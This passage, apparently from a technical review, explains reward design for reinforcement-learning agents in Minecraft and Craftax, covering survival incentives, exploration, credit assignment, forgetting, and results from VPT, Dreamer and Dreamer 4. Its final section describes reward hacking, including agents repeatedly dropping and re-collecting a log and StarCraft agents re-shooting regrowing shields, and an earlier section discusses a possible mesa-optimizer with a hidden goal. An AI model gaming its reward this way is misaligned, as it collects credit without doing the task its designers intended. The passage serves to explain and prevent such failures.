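| Very advanced | 9 | 8 | 72 | Enter the fire realm, defeat the necromancer |
| All | 67 | | 226 | |

In early experiments, every achievement earned a reward of 1. Agents usually died soon after they went down into the dungeons, and they learned to stay on the surface. In an invented example, an agent can expect four more basic achievements if it stays on the surface, or it can enter the dungeon and defeat one orc before it dies. With equal rewards, staying earns 4 and going down earns 2. The tiers raise the reward for going down to 6 and leave the reward for staying at 4.

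The tiers got agents into the dungeon, although even the best agents hardly got past its first floor. The tiers also changed what agents did on the surface. As training went on, agents less often defeated zombies, which live only there and are worth a reward of 1.

### Making an agent value its life

Craftax has no penalty for dying apart from the small penalty for lost health, but its agents still learned to avoid the place where they died, because death ends the episode. An agent that expects a return of $V$ from continuing loses $V$ when it dies. This loss is large when a lot of reward is still within reach, but an agent that has already unlocked everything it knows how to unlock loses almost nothing, so training gives it little reason to be careful.

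Whether an agent benefits from staying alive depends on the sign of the rewards. For example, an agent might lose 1 point on every step until it finds a diamond, a penalty the designer meant to encourage speed. If the agent has not learned how to find one, it loses 1,000 points by wandering for 1,000 steps but only 1 by jumping into lava straight away, because dying stops the penalty.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a general version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. They first show that death is equivalent to entering a state with a reward of zero for ever. If all other rewards are zero or more, the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it, provided it can still earn something by living. If all other rewards are negative, it picks such an action whenever one is available.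 Shifting every reward by the same amount can therefore turn one kind of agent into the other. In a task of fixed length the shift would make no difference, because every policy would gain or lose the same total. When the agent can die, adding $b$ to each reward changes the return of a life of $T$ steps by

$$b\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}) = b\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

which grows with $T$. A positive $b$ favours long lives and a negative $b$ favours short ones.

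Researchers have found both effects in adversarial imitation learning, a method in which a second network scores how closely the agent's behaviour resembles an expert's, and the score becomes the reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes agents that move in loops or take tiny steps near the expert's path, because a common form of this reward is always positive and finishing the task would stop it from accumulating. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this survival bias, and uses the term termination bias for the reverse case, in which the reward is always negative and the agent ends the episode as soon as it can.

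A designer can also let the return continue through death, so that dying only moves the agent back to the start. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) removed the end-of-episode signal because it revealed information about the game's real objective. Its agents earned reward for situations they could not yet predict, and they still tended to avoid dying because it returned them to the start of the game, the part they already knew best. Minecraft would suit this treatment, since an agent that died would only drop its items and have to walk back to collect them.

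### Death penalties, survival bonuses and hiding

The more obvious way to discourage death is to subtract something for it. Suppose an action earns $R$ with probability $p$ and otherwise kills the agent, at a penalty of $P$, while doing nothing earns zero. The action is worth taking only if

$$pR - (1-p)P > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{P}{P+R}$$

If the penalty for failure is twice the reward for success, the agent must succeed in more than two thirds of its attempts for its average reward to be positive. A beginner succeeds less often than that, and it won't improve if it learns to stop trying.

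*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes agents trained on a game similar to Frogger, in which the agent crosses a road and then a river, where it has to land on a lilypad. One agent's penalty for drowning was twice its reward for reaching a lilypad. The penalty kept it out of the water, so it never reached one. It usually stayed in the grass between the road and the river until a car hit it.

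A bonus for each step alive can cause hiding in a different way, because the agent earns reward while it hides. At a bonus of 0.01 per step and a discount factor of 0.999, staying safe forever is worth $0.01/(1-0.999) = 10$. An outing with a 10% risk of death then lowers the expected return by about 1, the same as the reward for a crafting table in VPT's list. At a bonus of 0.1 per step, the same outing would lower it by about 10, and the agent would do better to stay hidden than to go out for a diamond pickaxe.

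Ending the episode at death doesn't by itself encourage hiding, because an agent rewarded for milestones gets nothing for sitting still. The Craftax agents kept collecting achievements on the surface. Hiding becomes attractive when the agent is rewarded for staying safe, or when the penalty for failure is larger than any reward it knows how to get. The game's rules also matter. Hafner points out that in many earlier environments a player can survive by doing nothing, and designed Crafter so that an idle player runs out of food and water.

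### A Minecraft agent with a survival reward

One small project tried these ideas in Minecraft by fine-tuning VPT, which means training the existing network further with a new reward. The researchers started from a version that Baker and colleagues had trained to make a diamond pickaxe. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had fine-tuned a Minecraft agent explicitly for survival before. The table lists their rewards and how long the agent would have to stay alive to earn the same amount or, for a penalty, to make it up.

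| Event | Reward | Equivalent time alive |
|---|---|---|
| Each step alive | 0.0002 | – |
| New chunk of ground, 4 by 4 blocks | 2 | 8 minutes |
| New biome (a type of landscape, such as desert) | 100 | 6.9 hours |
| Each point of damage | −2 | 8 minutes |
| Death | −300 | 20.8 hours |

At 20 steps a second, an agent that survives for an hour collects the bonus of 0.0002 per step 72,000 times, which gives $72{,}000 \times 0.0002 = 14.4$, about a seventh of the reward for one new biome. Discounting shrinks the bonus further. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Baker and colleagues used, surviving forever earns 0.2 in total, a tenth of the reward for one new chunk.

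The survival reward is therefore mostly an exploration reward. A Minecraft player walks a little over four blocks a second, so an agent walking in a straight line through unexplored terrain enters a new chunk about once a second and earns about 2 each time. After roughly two and a half minutes, it has earned enough to offset the penalty for dying. This makes hiding a poor strategy, which is probably an advantage. The agent can learn caution only from the penalties for damage and death, and from the exploration reward it misses after dying.

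The researchers also noticed that the agents got little practice at night, when they needed it most. Monsters appear at night, so agents died more often then, and each death reset the game to daytime. To counter this, the researchers started 70% of episodes at a random time of night and 30% at a random time of day.

A rough calculation shows why the share of night starts needs to be so high. Suppose an agent always survives the ten minutes of daylight but lasts only one minute in the dark, and ignore dusk and dawn. If every episode starts in the morning, night makes up one minute in eleven, or 9% of the agent's experience. With 70% night starts, and an average of five minutes of daylight in the other episodes, the average episode has one minute of night and $0.3 \times 5 = 1.5$ minutes of day, so night makes up 40%. That is close to the 42% of a normal Minecraft day that the researchers define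 as night.

The researchers report that the trained agent explored new areas, avoided monsters, drowning and falls, and changed its behaviour between day and night. They judged it clearly better than the original at crossing terrain and avoiding monsters. But they give little quantitative evaluation, so it is hard to tell how much longer the agent survived, or whether the improvement came from the night starts, the penalties or the exploration rewards.

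### Five phases towards an iron sword

In a second experiment, the researchers tried to teach the agent to make an iron sword. They split the task into five phases, each with rewards for different materials, and started each phase with the network from the previous phase. The agent lost 50 points of reward for dying and 0.1 for every step. It made no meaningful progress. The researchers varied the main training settings over several orders of magnitude, but the agent either kept its old behaviour or began wandering at random.

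They took this as a sign of a mesa-optimizer, a term from AI safety research for a trained model that itself pursues a goal, possibly different from the one its designers trained it on. They thought VPT had picked up its own objective from imitating people and kept pursuing it despite the new rewards.

The first of the simpler explanations is the training method. Like Baker and colleagues, the researchers penalised the agent for choosing actions with different probabilities from those of an earlier version of itself. The penalty protects old skills but also directly discourages new behaviour. Baker and colleagues found that a large penalty stopped their agent from optimising the reward properly, while a small one didn't stop it from forgetting what it knew. The researchers report much the same two outcomes. To deal with the problem, Baker and colleagues started with a fairly strong penalty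 and reduced it by 0.05% after every round of training, so that it halved about every 1,400 rounds.

The agent may also have rarely received the new rewards. After imitating videos of the early game, but before any reinforcement learning, VPT made about one crafting table every two hours. Such a model almost never reaches iron, and a reward it doesn't reach can't change its policy. It isn't entirely clear which version of VPT the project used in this experiment. The version already trained for the diamond pickaxe makes an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, so it would have earned many of the new rewards from the start, which doesn't fit the lack of progress. The agent probably also had little training. If the reported 10,000 steps per phase in ten parallel games is the total, it comes to 100,000 steps per phase, while Baker and colleagues trained on about 14 billion frames.

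Because of the penalty of 0.1 per step, an agent that finds no materials loses as much in 500 steps, or 25 seconds, as it would by dying. If death ended the episode, an agent that couldn't yet earn the rewards was better off dying early. The researchers don't describe agents killing themselves, so this incentive may not have affected the result, but it contradicts their statement that the agent had no incentive to do anything except the task.

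An agent that had learned to copy human actions and was penalized for changing its behaviour would fail in the same way without having any internal goal. The survival experiment is also evidence against a persistent hidden objective, because a closely related model changed its behaviour when the new reward arrived every few steps. A better test would remove the penalty for change and start the agent beside a crafting table with two iron ingots and a stick, so that it often made the sword by accident. If it received the reward regularly and still didn't learn, the simpler explanations would be less likely. Even then, to show that the agent was a mesa-optimizer, researchers would need evidence that it found new ways to reach the same goal when the old ones stopped working.

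### Rewards for items, without eating or shelter

The third experiment tested whether an agent would learn to survive when survival was useful only for earning other rewards. The researchers gave a reward of 1 for common items such as wood, dirt and cobblestone, 5 for coal, iron ore and planks, and 25 for anything rarer than iron ore. Eating, building a shelter and avoiding damage earned nothing. They started again from the version of VPT trained for the diamond pickaxe and ran the experiment in ordinary worlds with nights and monsters.

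The agent gathered both common and rare items effectively. It didn't learn to eat or build shelters, and it kept dying from hunger or at night. (The amounts also invite shortcuts, since one log worth 1 turns into four planks worth 5 each.)

Discounting may explain much of this result, which looks surprising because a longer life would have meant more items. If the project kept the discount factor of 0.999, a reward at the end of a 10,000-step night is worth, at dusk, about 0.00005 of its full value. An agent that shuts itself in and waits gives up whatever it could collect in the dark for almost nothing in return. Unless it can keep mining from inside the shelter, gathering until something kills it may be close to the best policy under this reward.

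The researchers conclude that some complex behaviours may be effectively unlearnable through standard reinforcement learning without demonstrations or a carefully divided reward. Their experiment is too small to support that, and Hafner's Crafter agent learned to wall itself in at night without demonstrations or a reward for shelter. But that agent was penalised immediately for each health point it lost, could place a stone with one action, and trained for 50 million steps. Minecraft shelters take far more actions to build, and the item reward did not change when a zombie hit the agent.

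## Why the rest of the game is hard to learn from these rewards

An agent can fail to learn the later parts of a game even when its reward covers them. It may never reach the event that earns the reward (the exploration problem), or it may reach it but have no way to tell which of its earlier actions helped (credit assignment). The quickest way to one reward can make the next one harder to get (deception), and training on early rewards can erase skills that the agent will need later (forgetting). Since 2022, several teams have trained agents that overcome these problems in Minecraft and Craftax by using recordings of human players, a learned model of the game, or much more practice, though some of these agents still succeed only rarely.

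### Reaching any reward at all

A random policy has a $1/2^{60}$ chance of making the 60 attacks in a row needed to get a log. Even if each of the roughly 14 billion frames Baker and colleagues trained on had started a new attempt, the chance of getting a log would have been about one in 80 million.

This calculation assumes that the policy stays random. An agent that attacks on 90% of its steps cuts the log in about one attempt out of 560, and at 99% it succeeds more than half the time. So the agent mainly needs to learn to keep the attack button pressed, and it can do this without knowing much about trees. But at 60% its chance is still about one in 20 trillion, so an agent that improves from 50% to 60% earns no reward for it.

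The Dreamer paper, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), gives an even smaller chance for a policy that picks one of 25 actions at random at each step. Its estimate is $(1/25)^{400}$, which is below $10^{-559}$. The 400 steps would be 20 seconds of chopping, but a log takes only three seconds by hand. With 60 steps, the chance would be about $10^{-84}$, which is still hopeless in practice.

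Craftax is easier for untrained agents, since most of its actions take a single step. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) ran an untrained network for 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps each, and it unlocked 14 of the 67 achievements at least once. Waking up, placing a plant and making a wooden pickaxe came easily. The network placed a stone in 1% of episodes and entered the dungeon in 0.4%. It never unlocked the other 53 achievements, and Cornelisse concludes that they appear to need some form of learning.

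A thousand episodes are too few, though, to tell whether an achievement is rare or impossible for an untrained agent. If the agent unlocks it once in 5,000 episodes on average, there is an 82% chance that it won't show up in 1,000. Cornelisse later trained an agent for 20 billion steps, enough for two million episodes of that length. At that rate, the achievement would turn up about 400 times.

The count also describes only the start of training. Each update changes the policy, and with it the achievements that the agent can stumble upon next, as in the earlier example of a diamond that takes twelve stages. Cornelisse uses the term reachability for this. (Rewards for novelty, which a later section covers, are another way to get an agent to new places sooner.)

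### Connecting a reward with earlier actions

Once an agent reaches a reward, the learning algorithm has to determine which earlier actions led to it, and this gets harder as the time between action and reward grows. Cornelisse notes that an episode of Craftax can last 100,000 steps and that many achievements require a particular combination of actions. Baker and colleagues report that human Minecraft players often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe.

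Discounting makes such a distant reward almost vanish. With their discount factor of 0.999, an action taken 10,000 steps before a reward gets credit for

$$0.999^{10{,}000} = e^{10{,}000 \,\ln 0.999} \approx e^{-10.005} \approx 0.000045$$

or about 0.005% of it. A diamond earns 8/3 in VPT's list, so from 10,000 steps away it adds about 0.00012 to the return. A single plank earns 0.05 straight away, about 400 times as much. Small random differences in how many planks the agent happens to craft are enough to drown out the diamond.

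The table shows how much of a reward remains at different distances, for VPT's discount factor and for the one that Dreamer uses.

| Steps until the reward | Time in Minecraft | VPT (0.999) | Dreamer (0.997) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 seconds | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 50 seconds | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 5,000 | 4 minutes 10 seconds | 0.007 | 0.0000003 |
| 10,000 | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 0.00005 | practically 0 |

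With a higher discount factor of 0.9999, a reward 10,000 steps away would still count for 37% of its value. But the return for each action would then also depend on chance events over the next several thousand steps, such as whether a monster appeared or a cave was nearby. Training would need many more episodes to average out their effects.

Milestones help by shortening the gap between an action and its reward. Dreamer discounts future rewards so steeply that the reward for the diamond has no practical influence on how the agent cuts its first tree, yet Dreamer still finds diamonds. It learns to cut trees because logs, planks and a crafting table all earn rewards soon afterwards, and it learns later skills from later milestones in the same way. The longest gap between consecutive rewards therefore matters much more than the total length of the task.

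Learned value estimates help to cover these stretches. Alongside the policy, most current methods train a second network, often called a critic, to predict the return from each state. If $V(s)$ is its prediction for state $s$, then after each step training calculates

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

which is positive if the step turned out better than the critic expected. Suppose that an agent walks into a cave full of iron ore. The step earns no reward, but the critic's prediction rises from 2 to 3, so $\delta_t = 0 + 0.999 \times 3 - 2 \approx 1$. Training makes the agent more likely to enter such caves without waiting for it to mine, smelt and craft anything.

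The critic learns these predictions from experience, working backwards. After the agent has mined ore in a few caves, the critic predicts a higher return for the inside of a cave. It then learns to predict a higher return for the entrance, because the entrance leads to a state with a high predicted return, and later for the hillside outside.

Baker and colleagues combine the values of $\delta$ from many steps into a single estimate of how good an action was:

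$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}$$

With $\lambda$ set to 0.95, the weight halves about every 13 steps, so anything that happens more than a few seconds after an action affects how that action is reinforced almost entirely through the critic's predictions. Dreamer relies on its critic even more, because it trains its policy on predicted sequences of just 16 steps, less than a second of Minecraft, and uses the critic to estimate all rewards after that.

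A critic can't predict a reward the agent has never received. Until the agent gets its first diamond, the estimated value of an iron pickaxe includes only the pickaxe's own reward and any other rewards the agent has received after making one. Value estimates credit earlier steps for rewards the agent has already found, but they don't help it find new ones.

### When the quickest reward leads the wrong way

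A reward is deceptive when the fastest way to earn the next part of it makes later parts harder to earn. Baker and colleagues describe an example in their own reward list. After making a wooden pickaxe at a crafting table, the agent earns its next reward fastest by digging straight down for cobblestone. But it needs a crafting table to turn the cobblestone into a stone pickaxe, and it has left the table on the surface. It would do better to spend a few seconds picking up the table before digging.

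An example with invented numbers shows why this is hard for an agent to learn. Suppose that picking up the table takes 60 steps, that the agent could make the stone pickaxe 300 steps later, and that it never makes one without the table. Eleven blocks of cobblestone earn a total reward of 1, and delaying them by 60 steps lowers their value by about 0.06. The stone pickaxe also earns 1, which is worth $0.999^{360} \approx 0.70$ when the agent decides whether to pick up the table.

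An agent that can already make stone pickaxes gives up 0.06 in reward by picking up the table and gains 0.70 by making the pickaxe. A beginner that succeeds in one attempt out of a hundred gains only 0.007 on average, so picking up the table lowers its return. The agent needs to succeed about once in twelve attempts to break even. Below that rate, training pushes it to leave the table behind, so it also loses chances to practise making the pickaxe.

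An agent can therefore earn the highest return from this list of rewards without playing badly, and one that played perfectly would pick up the table. The difficulty comes from the order in which an agent learns. Raising the reward for the stone pickaxe from 1 to 10 would help, because the break-even point would fall to about one success in 120 attempts. The tiers in Craftax work similarly, but no increase in the reward helps an agent whose chance of success is zero.

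Cornelisse gives an example from Craftax, where gathering materials on the surface for armour makes the dungeon easier to survive but exposes the agent to monsters. An agent that dies quickly in the dungeon with or without armour gains nothing by taking that risk.

Baker and colleagues report that the VPT agent eventually got around the problem with the table by learning to return to objects it had placed earlier, including crafting tables. However, it had a large advantage because it had started by imitating people, who already do this.

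### Losing skills before they earn anything

An agent can learn many skills at once by imitation and then lose them during reinforcement learning, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The skills share the same network weights, so training that makes the agent better at chopping wood also changes what it would do in front of a furnace. If the agent never reaches a furnace, it receives no reward that would correct the damage.

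Baker and colleagues were particularly worried about smelting. Their model had been pretrained on videos of people smelting iron, so it might have been able to do it if given ore, fuel and a furnace. But it never gathered all of these by itself, and it could have lost the skill by the time reinforcement learning had taught it to collect the materials.

To prevent this, they used the penalty for changed behaviour described in the previous section. Its formula is

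$$L = \rho\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{pt}, \pi_\theta), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{pt}, \pi_\theta) = \sum_a \pi_{pt}(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi_{pt}(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)}$$

where $\pi_{pt}$ is a frozen copy of the pretrained policy, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, and the sum runs over all possible actions in the current situation. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero if they are identical. The coefficient $\rho$ sets how much the penalty counts compared with the reward.

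For example, suppose the frozen policy uses a furnace 10% of the time when it stands in front of one. If the new policy does so 5% of the time, the divergence is about 0.02. At 0.1%, the divergence is 0.37, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The penalty is therefore small for moderate changes but large for dropping an action completely.

With the gradual reduction described earlier, $\rho$ fell from 0.2 to about 0.027 over the roughly 4,000 rounds of training.

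The KL penalty also helps with exploration. Reinforcement learning usually includes an entropy bonus, a small term that favours spreading probability evenly over the actions. When no action looks better than another, this bonus makes the agent act at random, which in Minecraft means twitching on the spot. Baker and colleagues replaced the bonus with the KL penalty, so an agent with no reward to pursue behaves like a human player, who is much more likely to wander into a cave or chop down a tree.

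### What the VPT runs found in 2022

Most of these runs started from a model trained by imitation. Baker and colleagues paid people to play for about 2,000 hours and recorded their key presses and mouse movements. They used the recordings to train a network to infer from video which keys a player pressed, then applied it to about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet. They pretrained the model to copy the inferred actions. For an "early-game" version, they continued the imitation training on videos whose descriptions contained phrases such as "new world".

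They then trained four agents by reinforcement learning with the same list of rewards, in which one complete pass earns 40.

| Starting network | Extra term in training | Reward | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Entropy bonus | Almost none | Occasional sticks |
| Pretrained model | KL penalty | Near 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
| Early-game model | KL penalty | 25 | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
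| Early-game model | None | Low | Crafting tables |

The agent that started from scratch never learned to collect logs reliably. It sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves, a slow method that requires no wood.

The pretrained agent's reward of 13 is about the total the list gives for all the wood and stone items (8), three blocks of iron ore (4) and a little coal. The agent built furnaces but didn't learn to smelt the ore in them. Baker and colleagues think its chance of smelting by accident was too low, even when it had the materials. Starting from the early-game model nearly doubled the reward, although as far as they could see, the extra imitation had only made existing behaviours more frequent. For example, the early-game model crafted about one table every two hours of play instead of one every five. Apparently this was enough for the agent to learn to get the later items.

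That agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of its ten-minute episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 57% and 15% for people with the same goal. But people were much better at the final step, making the diamond pickaxe, which they did in 12% of episodes.

Without the KL penalty, the agent stopped improving after about 100,000 of more than a million episodes. It learned to get logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, the four items the early-game model could already get before reinforcement learning. This is consistent with forgetting, since the agent kept the skills that earned rewards from the start and lost the others.

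The comparison isn't conclusive, because the agent without a penalty was trained at a lower learning rate, meaning each update moved its weights less. At the normal rate, it didn't even learn to collect logs. Baker and colleagues tried five rates and used the best one, about a seventh of the normal rate. They suspect that the penalty also keeps early updates from going too far, so some of its benefit may come from faster and more stable learning instead of from preserving old skills. They also ran each experiment only once.

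A preliminary comparison suggests that a model may also forget skills during imitation. Baker and colleagues trained another version of the model on recordings of people building houses. It could already make wooden and stone tools, and at first its reward rose faster than the early-game model's. After 800,000 episodes, the early-game model overtook it and started to show signs of smelting iron. One possible reason is that people with ten minutes to build a house don't smelt much, so imitating them may have weakened that skill.

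These were striking results in 2022, when no other agent had crafted a diamond pickaxe, but Minecraft agents have since gone much further. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) told four general-purpose AI agents to defeat the Ender Dragon. Playing on Easy difficulty, the team had iron tools after 14 minutes and killed the dragon after just over 27 hours and 605 deaths. The agents followed an instruction rather than learning from a reward for each item. They also wrote programs using a library of Minecraft commands, so they never had to discover that cutting down a tree means holding down a button. For these reasons, we can't infer much from their success about whether an agent can learn the game from reward.

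### Dreamer: diamonds without human recordings

Dreamer comes closer to answering that, because it learned to find diamonds without watching anyone play. But Hafner and colleagues changed the game first. Blocks break within a few steps, crafting an item takes a single action instead of dragging ingredients with a mouse, and the agent chooses from only 25 actions. The jump action also presses the forward key and lasts a fifth of a second, because the game sometimes missed shorter presses. Besides the image, the agent receives counts of over 400 kinds of item and its levels of health, hunger and breath.

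These changes remove most of the difficulty of getting the first log, but the agent still has to search a long time for iron and diamonds and collect the right materials in the right order.

Dreamer replaced human recordings with a learned model of the game, called a world model. The model compresses each observation into a short description, then uses that description and an action to predict the next description, the reward and whether the episode will continue. The policy practises on sequences that the model generates, each starting from a real moment in the agent's past.

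If the reward is zero for 5,000 steps in a row, an agent that learns only from reward gets very little out of them. A world model can learn from every frame, so it can still use those steps to learn that trees stay where they are and that water flows downhill. On 14 tasks from different domains, Hafner and colleagues blocked either the image predictions or the reward and value predictions from shaping the model's internal representations. Blocking the image predictions hurt performance far more. The reward still determines what the policy is trained to do, but the network can learn to interpret images without it.

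Dreamer also learns more from rare successes. It stores up to five million past steps and trains on about 32 stored steps for every new one it takes, so it can learn from its first iron pickaxe many times.

Dreamer's return scaling also affects exploration. Many methods divide returns by their typical spread so that they can handle both games with rewards around one and games with rewards in the thousands. When rewards are sparse, the spread is close to zero, and dividing by it amplifies random noise until the noise outweighs the entropy bonus. Dreamer never scales returns up, so the entropy bonus stays relatively strong while the agent has found few rewards, and the agent keeps trying different things.

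Hafner and colleagues trained ten Dreamer agents for 100 million steps each, about 58 days of play at normal speed, and all ten found at least one diamond. Three older algorithms, IMPALA, Rainbow and PPO, played the same modified game for the same rewards. Some got as far as the iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond. Their average returns were 7.1, 6.3 and 5.1 out of 12, compared with Dreamer's 9.1. All four algorithms had the same easier controls, so the controls alone can't explain why only Dreamer found diamonds.

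All ten Dreamer agents found a diamond, but they did not do so reliably. In an earlier version of the work, Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer obtained a diamond in 0.4% of its episodes at the end of training, or one episode in 250. Each episode lasts up to half an hour.

### Dreamer 4: learning inside a model of recorded play

Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft from recordings, without playing the game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used 2,541 hours of play by the VPT project's paid players, including records of their key presses and mouse movements. They were interested in problems such as robotics, where letting a half-trained agent practise in the real world is slow or dangerous.

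Training had three stages:

1. A world model learned to predict the next video frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. The network learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards. The rewards came from events in the recordings, such as a player crafting a pickaxe, which the researchers sorted into 20 tasks.
3. The policy practised inside the world model. The model generated the frames, the reward predictor supplied the rewards, and reinforcement learning improved the policy as it would in the real game.

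The agent doesn't have to find iron and diamonds by exploring, because the players in the recordings had already found them. The 20 tasks shorten the gaps between actions and rewards, since the agent works on one task at a time and each has its own reward. In the tests, the researchers gave the agent a fixed sequence of prompts for the tasks leading to a diamond, so it didn't have to discover the order of the technology tree.

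To keep the policy close to human behaviour, Dreamer 4 uses a KL penalty as VPT did, but with the two policies swapped:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{prior}}) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\text{prior}}(a)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{prior}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy that imitates the players. Dreamer 4's penalty is largest when the agent starts doing something the players almost never did, whereas VPT's is largest when the agent stops doing something the old policy did. If an action's probability rises from 0.1% to 10%, the penalty is 0.37 in Dreamer 4's version and 0.10 in VPT's. The larger penalty suits an agent that trains on a world model's predictions, because the model was trained on few examples of what follows an unusual action.

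Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 real one-hour episodes with ordinary mouse and keyboard controls. It reached every item up to the stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found diamonds in 0.7%. They also fine-tuned Gemma 3, a general model for text and images, to imitate the same players, and it made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes.

Comparing Dreamer 4 before and after the third stage is more informative, since nothing else changed. Practice inside the world model made the agent faster and more reliable, and the improvement was larger for the harder items. Reinforcement learning therefore improved on imitation alone, without any new experience of the real game.

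The world model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes become blurry or turn into other items. Progress in the game depends on what the player is carrying, so these limits could well hold the agent back, although the researchers didn't test that directly.

The three projects differ in almost everything that affects the success rate:

| | VPT, from the early-game model | Dreamer | Dreamer 4 |
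|---|---|---|---|
| Human play | 70,000 hours of video, about 2,000 hours with recorded keys | None | 2,541 hours with recorded keys |
| Steps played in Minecraft during reinforcement learning | About 14 billion | 100 million | None |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | 25 actions, faster mining, one-step crafting | Mouse and keyboard |
| Longest episode | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Episodes with a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

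VPT finds diamonds at by far the highest rate, and in the shortest episodes, but it also had by far the most human video and practice. Dreamer and Dreamer 4 each lacked either the video or the practice, and both find diamonds much less often.

### Twenty billion steps of Craftax

If the game runs fast enough, more practice can overcome much of this difficulty. Matthews and colleagues rewrote Crafter as Craftax-Classic, which runs up to 250 times faster than the original. In this version, the standard algorithm PPO can take a billion steps in under an hour on one graphics processor, and it then earns 90% of the highest possible reward on average. In Hafner's original tests on Crafter, PPO took a million steps and earned a reward of only 4.2 out of 22.

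A world model can replace much of this practice. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) reports an agent that reached 67.4% of the maximum reward on Craftax-Classic after one million steps, compared with 53.2% for Dreamer. The agent's score is about three quarters of PPO's, with a thousandth of the experience. PPO's approach is simpler when a game runs fast, as Craftax-Classic does. Minecraft runs too slowly for most teams to train this way, so a world model is worth the extra work there.

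Agents took longer to do well in the full version of Craftax, which has dungeons and 67 achievements. Cornelisse trained an agent on it with PPO for 20 billion steps, starting from random weights and without any human play. The agent earned an average return of 162, which is 71% of the maximum. It made armour, learned to cast fireballs and reached the fire realm on level 6, whereas the agents in the original experiments had mostly stopped at the first dungeon floor.

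The network and the game matter as well as the number of steps. Cornelisse's network has 14 million weights and a memory that carries information from one step to the next, which helps when the agent needs to act on something it saw a while ago. Craftax also suits this approach because its list of achievements has few large gaps. An untrained agent already enters the dungeon in four episodes out of a thousand, which is plenty to learn from given enough episodes. If the same agent had to hold a button for 60 steps before its first reward, 20 billion steps would not be nearly enough.

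## How agents earn the reward without doing the task

The agents in the previous section mostly failed because they didn't reach the reward, but an agent can also collect plenty of reward without doing the task. This is called reward hacking. It happens because training makes any behaviour that earns reward more likely, whether or not the designer intended it. In Minecraft and similar games, the reward code usually has one of three faults. It may reward the agent repeatedly for something it can undo, test for success incorrectly, or measure something that is only correlated with the goal.

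### Payment loops

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 every time a log enters its inventory. It cuts one log, drops it and picks it up again. The log count goes from 0 to 1 a second time, so the code gives another reward of 1.

Say that each round takes 50 steps, most of them spent waiting, because Minecraft doesn't let players pick up an item straight after throwing it. Say also that finding and cutting a fresh log takes 100 steps. In a ten-minute episode of 12,000 steps, the agent earns 240 by throwing the same log and 120 by cutting trees. Discounting doesn't remove the problem. A reward of 1 every $n$ steps, for ever, is worth

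$$\gamma^n + \gamma^{2n} + \gamma^{3n} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^n}{1-\gamma^n}$$

At a discount factor of 0.999, this comes to about 19.5 for throwing the log and 9.5 for cutting trees. The loop is also easy to discover, since dropping an item takes a single key press, while cutting a log takes 60 attacks in a row.

Disabling the drop key wouldn't be enough to prevent these loops. If the reward is for breaking logs, the agent can place a log and break it again. If the reward is for every ingot crafted, the agent can craft nine iron ingots into a block and then turn the block back into nine ingots, collecting nine rewards each time. The furnace bug in MineRL's competition software, described earlier, was the same kind of loop.

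*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their developers, includes a case from the war game StarCraft II. Mikayel Samvelyan and his colleagues rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, counting damage to shields as well as to health. Some units regrow their shields, and the agents learned to leave these units alive, wait for the shields to recover and shoot the shields down again.

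### Paying only the first time

The simplest fix is to reward the agent for each item only once, or up to a limit. With a once-only reward, the agent can still throw its log and pick it up again, but it earns nothing more for doing so.

To do this, the code has to record which milestones it has already rewarded. The reward then depends on the past as well as on the current state of the game, while the standard theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the current state contains all the relevant information. The usual solution is to include the record in the state. With twelve milestones, each either rewarded or not, there are up to $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ possible records, although the technology tree rules out most of them. Dreamer's extra input, the highest count of each item so far, gives the agent this information.

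A limit on rewards has to cover every item that the agent can lose and regain. Baker and colleagues set no limit for diamonds. If their code rewarded every increase in the inventory, an agent could have repeatedly dropped one diamond and picked it up again, getting a reward of 8/3 each time. They don't report this happening, and the agent would have had little chance to learn it because it found diamonds in only about a fifth of its episodes.

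A designer can also let the payment shrink instead of stopping it. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, trained NetHack agents on rewards for the game's text messages, using a reward model based on a language model's preferences. They divided the reward for each message by the cube of the number of times it had appeared in the episode. A message worth 1 the first time is worth 1/8 the second time and 1/27 the third. Even endless repetition earns only

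$$1 + \frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{27} + \frac{1}{64} + \dots \approx 1.2$$

Without the division, the agent got stuck in loops. The language model ranked messages about handling weapons and armour highly, and the agent kept trying to use these items even though that version of the game had no action for this.

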